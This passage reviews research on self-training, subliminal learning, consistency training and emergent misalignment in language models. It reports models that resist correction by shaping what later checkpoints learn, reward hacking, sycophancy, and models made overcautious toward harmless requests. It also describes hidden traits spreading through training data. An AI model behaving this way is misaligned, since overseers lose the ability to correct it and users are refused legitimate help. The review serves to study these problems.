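A student can beat its teacher if it learns the teacher's correct labels more easily than the mistakes. Suppose someone flips 30% of a large set of correct labels at random. The true rule still matches 70% of the labels, and no other rule can be expected to match more on new examples, so a student that learns a general rule will tend to learn the true one. If the teacher is instead wrong about every long question, the rule "give the correct answer, but reverse it when the question is long" fits all the labels, and a student can learn that rule just as well.

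Burns and colleagues tested both cases with simple classifiers on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly and hardly improved on it. In the other version, the labels were just as accurate but the mistakes were random, and the student was far more accurate than its labels.

In an extreme version of the first case, the researchers used language models and added the supervisor's opinion to each prompt, such as "I think this is correct." The student could then match every label by repeating the opinion. It recovered on average 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original prompts. This is strong evidence that weak-to-strong gains depend on the supervisor's errors being hard to learn.

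Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted mistakes in the self-generated sums. Replacing answers with random numbers did less damage than changing or dropping a few of the last digits, which resembled the model's real mistakes. The model also memorised its own errors. Its accuracy on 19-digit sums that it had once labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds, yet it could still learn to add longer numbers correctly. The mistakes didn't spread beyond the affected sums as long as there weren't too many. After 20 rounds, the model tolerated more planted errors than after five.

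This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that random errors were worse than ICM's own. But they put the labels in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning on thousands of examples gives random errors a chance to cancel out.

The explanation is least helpful when a model trains only on its own answers, because it can reproduce mistakes it has just made. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by taking a vote among separately trained models. Weak-to-strong training has a similar advantage. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because they had trouble imitating a weaker model. The researchers warn that future models may be very good at imitating people, which would let human mistakes spread more easily.

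To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term is a form of self-training, and it works only if the student's confident answers are mostly right. It helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. Of the changes the research group EleutherAI tried in its own weak-to-strong experiments, only a loss of this kind showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

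More labels don't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to ten digits, then trained each on between 10,000 and a million of its own answers to 11-digit sums. For models that started below 98% accuracy on 11 digits, larger sets made the results worse. Every run used the same number of training steps on 11-digit sums, so models with more data saw a greater variety of mistakes and fewer repeats. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified kind of network. In one range of conditions, the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels lies between two limits, while in another, more labels help as long as the student is large enough.

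This may be another reason why Shrivastava and colleagues gained so little from about 30,000 self-labelled examples. With enough data, a student can learn the pattern in its teacher's mistakes as well as the rule behind the correct labels. Burns and colleagues saw this within a single pass through the data. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires golden labels.

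## Experiments on behaviour that spreads through self-generated data

A model's outputs reflect its preferences and habits as well as its knowledge, so training on them can spread behaviour that nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the same model that trained on these lists began to favour owls too.

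### Owls in a list of numbers

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a chat model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This goes in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The model is now the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of random number sequences.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. This removed 23–38% of the replies in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, and they kept 10,000 of the rest.
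4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these replies without the owl instruction. Then ask it for its favourite animal.

A control student trains on numbers the same model wrote without the owl instruction. If only the first student favours owls, training on numbers in general can't be the cause of the preference. Cloud and colleagues also tried misaligned teachers, and replaced the numbers with code or written reasoning.

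Their main experiments used a fine-tuning service for GPT-4 models that is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore repeated the work with open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Qwen2.5-7B again picked up animal preferences, and the effect was stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

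The effect was far from universal. Training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name that animal, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Some students also became generally erratic. On the animal questions, the share of Qwen's replies that properly answered the question fell from about 99% to 50%.

The preference is hard to detect in the data. A simple classifier could barely tell the panda-preferring model's sequences from the control sequences, with an AUROC of 0.53. But a student model trains on 10,000 sequences, so a bias too slight to notice in any one of them can add up.

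Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number frequencies alone can produce the effect. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched how often the teacher used each number, which removed any other pattern. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small base models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier researchers had tried similar replacements with chat models and found that almost none of the effect transferred, so frequencies are probably only one of several patterns that transmit it.

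Preferences can also spread through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five animal preferences spread strongly through training on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that transmission mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different starting models. They gave a mathematical reason, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose the teacher is the starting model after one small training step s, which gave it the trait. Its outputs on any input then differ from the starting model's by about Js, where J records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If a copy of the starting model takes one small step to reduce this difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJs. The overlap between the two steps is

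s · (JᵀJs) = |Js|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, even if the inputs are unrelated to owls. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for other reasons, so it can move partly in the opposite direction.

The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also covers only one small training step, whereas real students take many. Finally, it assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters, so it doesn't apply when the teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in having an owl instruction in its prompt. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the argument to many steps, but in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

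More recent results show that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted how many favoured the target animal more than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of runs in this group. The table covers number sequences and gives the median rise in the animal's probability within the group.

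| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also works for prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured how the owl-style instruction shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The student's shift became steadily more similar to the teacher's during training, while the shifts in control students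 showed little similarity to it.

When they then removed the teacher's shift while the teacher wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's shift after training removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Across 16 animals, the vectors that worked best when added directly also tended to transmit best. These results are good causal evidence that one direction in the activations accounts for most of the effect.

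The same vector changes different models' numbers in different ways, which would explain why transmission between models is weak. A vector from OLMo made Qwen's owl-style numbers harder for OLMo to predict. Blank and colleagues suggest that a vector also has some effects that most models share, and these might account for the small transfers in the table.

### How easily the effect disappears

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. The rank sets the size of these matrices. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves. Wolves appeared in 1% of the students' answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the students were trained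 with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

The title is slightly too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transmission with full fine-tuning, though only in a model with 160 million parameters. They also got it with plain gradient descent, which had not worked for Blank and colleagues. Training settings clearly matter, but no single one seems essential.

The preference for wolves also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when Nief and colleagues tested them without it, wolves appeared in only 13% of answers. They also removed most of the effect by switching off the added matrices at the word "Qwen".

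Demonstrations of subliminal learning typically rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Student models need far less variety when they learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In that setting, Tang and colleagues reused a few hundred texts and got about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000 different ones.

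In the simplest form of self-training, a model trains on exact samples of its own output, which changes nothing on average. A trait can spread only if something makes the training data differ from what the model being trained would produce, such as a prompt, a filter or an earlier round of training. Bootstrapping usually involves at least one of these. Subliminal learning shows that traits can spread this way, but the researchers deliberately chose strong traits, and self-labelling on maths problems may transmit very little.

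### Ten generations of owls

A trait that survives one round of training on model outputs might grow or fade over many. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to mention owls whenever someone asked for an animal. Each copy generated numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, which generated numbers to train the next, and so on for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

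Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' replies passed the number filter, so these rates don't represent a typical chain. In a fourth chain, the teacher replied mostly in words, few replies passed the filter, and the trait disappeared immediately.

Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding a student's shift to the original model, also without the prompt, made it mention owls in up to 19% of its answers on average across the three chains. A test of behaviour alone can therefore miss a trait that a different prompt would bring out.

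*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question with ordinary text that openly expressed a trait. The seven traits included sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and a superstitious belief in luck. When each round fine-tuned the original model on the previous model's answers, traits mostly held steady or faded. They rarely grew, and a small change in training could reverse the result. In one case, the belief in luck grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded when it had trained on 26. When a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up replying mostly with lucky emojis.

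Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Roe and colleagues kept updating the same model, using the latest version's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When they restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. Majority-vote training may be more exposed to this growth than STaR, because it keeps updating one model while STaR restarts each round. However, the growth here came from systematically favouring newer answers over older ones, which a majority vote doesn't do.

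### Teaching a model to ignore flattery cues

Consistency training deliberately uses the difference between two prompts. Chua and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The model first answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. Researchers then add a misleading remark, such as "I like answer A", and fine-tune the model to give the same answer. They don't need to check whether that answer was correct. Training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others.

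Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to five Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The table shows, in percentages, how often each model resisted a user's wrong suggestion and how accurate it was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, when the user made no suggestion.

| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
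|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

Sycophancy fell in every model, and accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. Using the model's own answers seems to be part of the reason. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its MMLU score dropped to 66.4%.

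They used the same method against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also became too cautious. It answered 73.1% of a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1%.

The training teaches models to discount the cue without teaching them to judge whether it is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. This makes sense because a model can satisfy the training objective perfectly by ignoring every hint.

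Every training hint came before the question, and the improvement was usually much smaller when a hint came after the answer options. One version of the training, which makes the model's activations match across the two prompts, removed 82% of Llama's hint-following when the hint came before the options but only 17% when it came after them, even for hints that had been about equally persuasive before training.

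The mechanism behind the habit also remained. Gupta and colleagues studied a few attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text) that were known to carry hints to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they have without the hint corrected 60–91% of the remaining mistakes, compared with at most 12% for random heads.

### When the model's own answers are the problem

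Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on plain prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) dropped this assumption. They fine-tuned open models to have faults such as sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), then applied seven consistency methods to them.

The activation-matching method lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. Chua and colleagues' method lowered reward hacking by 49 points and raised sycophancy by 10, although the increase in sycophancy varied so much between runs that it could be chance. Africa and Mani point out that these models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so training on their own answers made them more sycophantic.

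They suggest that consistency methods strengthen faults that look similar across answers and weaken faults that vary. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, whereas the reward hacks took many forms. As a control, they fine-tuned models on their own greedy answers without choosing between answers or revising them. Reward hacking still fell somewhat, but sycophancy stayed about the same. Choosing and revising answers therefore seem to cause much of the growth in sycophancy.

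This was mainly a problem for base models. In Llama models already trained as assistants, sycophancy hardly changed on average. Africa and Mani also tried to include subliminal learning among the faults they studied but dropped it because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and datasets.

### Bad code and a bad character

Emergent misalignment is another case where narrow training changes a model broadly, but the training data come from outside the model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic ways on prompts unrelated to code, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the prompts presented it as educational.

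The educational control suggests that the model responds to what the code implies about its author. One proposal is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. Someone who secretly gives a user dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, so if fine-tuning makes the model more likely to imitate this kind of character in general, its answers about other subjects will change too.

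*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into separate features. The feature that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature, was also highly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Jailbreaks that ask a model to play a different character activated it too.

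Steering shows that this feature can produce misaligned behaviour, but not that every case of emergent misalignment depends on it. The evidence also concerns training on data from outside the model. For self-generated data, Blank and colleagues found a similar mechanism, a single direction that changes behaviour in general, but the trait involved was a love of owls, which is a preference and not a whole character. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) comes closer to showing that a whole character can spread, because it found that transmission extends systematically to related traits.

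The majority-vote studies didn't test whether training a model on its own maths answers shifts its character, so they don't show that it does. Training on a model's own answers can also weaken emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani induced emergent misalignment by training models on data such as risky financial advice, and 72% of the consistency runs then reduced it.

### Traits that pay off everywhere

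In reinforcement learning, a trait can also spread because it increases reward on many tasks. If a model trains on 50 tasks, a trick that works on only one is reinforced on that task alone, while a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, is reinforced on all 50.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The less likely the model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied the training has to be before this reasoning becomes dominant, and the relationship roughly follows a power law. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which training amplifies what is already common in the starting model.

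These are predictions about rewards in general, not findings about models that reward themselves. The same reasoning should apply to a majority-vote reward, since a model that gives the same answer to every question always earns the reward. Majority-vote training typically collapses this way, and Ding's shared parameter works in much the same way. We can still only guess whether such training also spreads traits like flattery.

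A model could also influence what it learns by choosing its outputs with training in mind. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes consider how their current behaviour will affect later checkpoints, and that they sometimes describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. A model that did this could prevent training from changing its goals, whether those goals were good or bad.

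Such behaviour doesn't show how much a model can change the next one, and the reasoning behind it can be hard to interpret. OpenAI observed that by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. If a model did choose its labels during self-labelling to influence what the next model learned, a consistency check might not reveal this.
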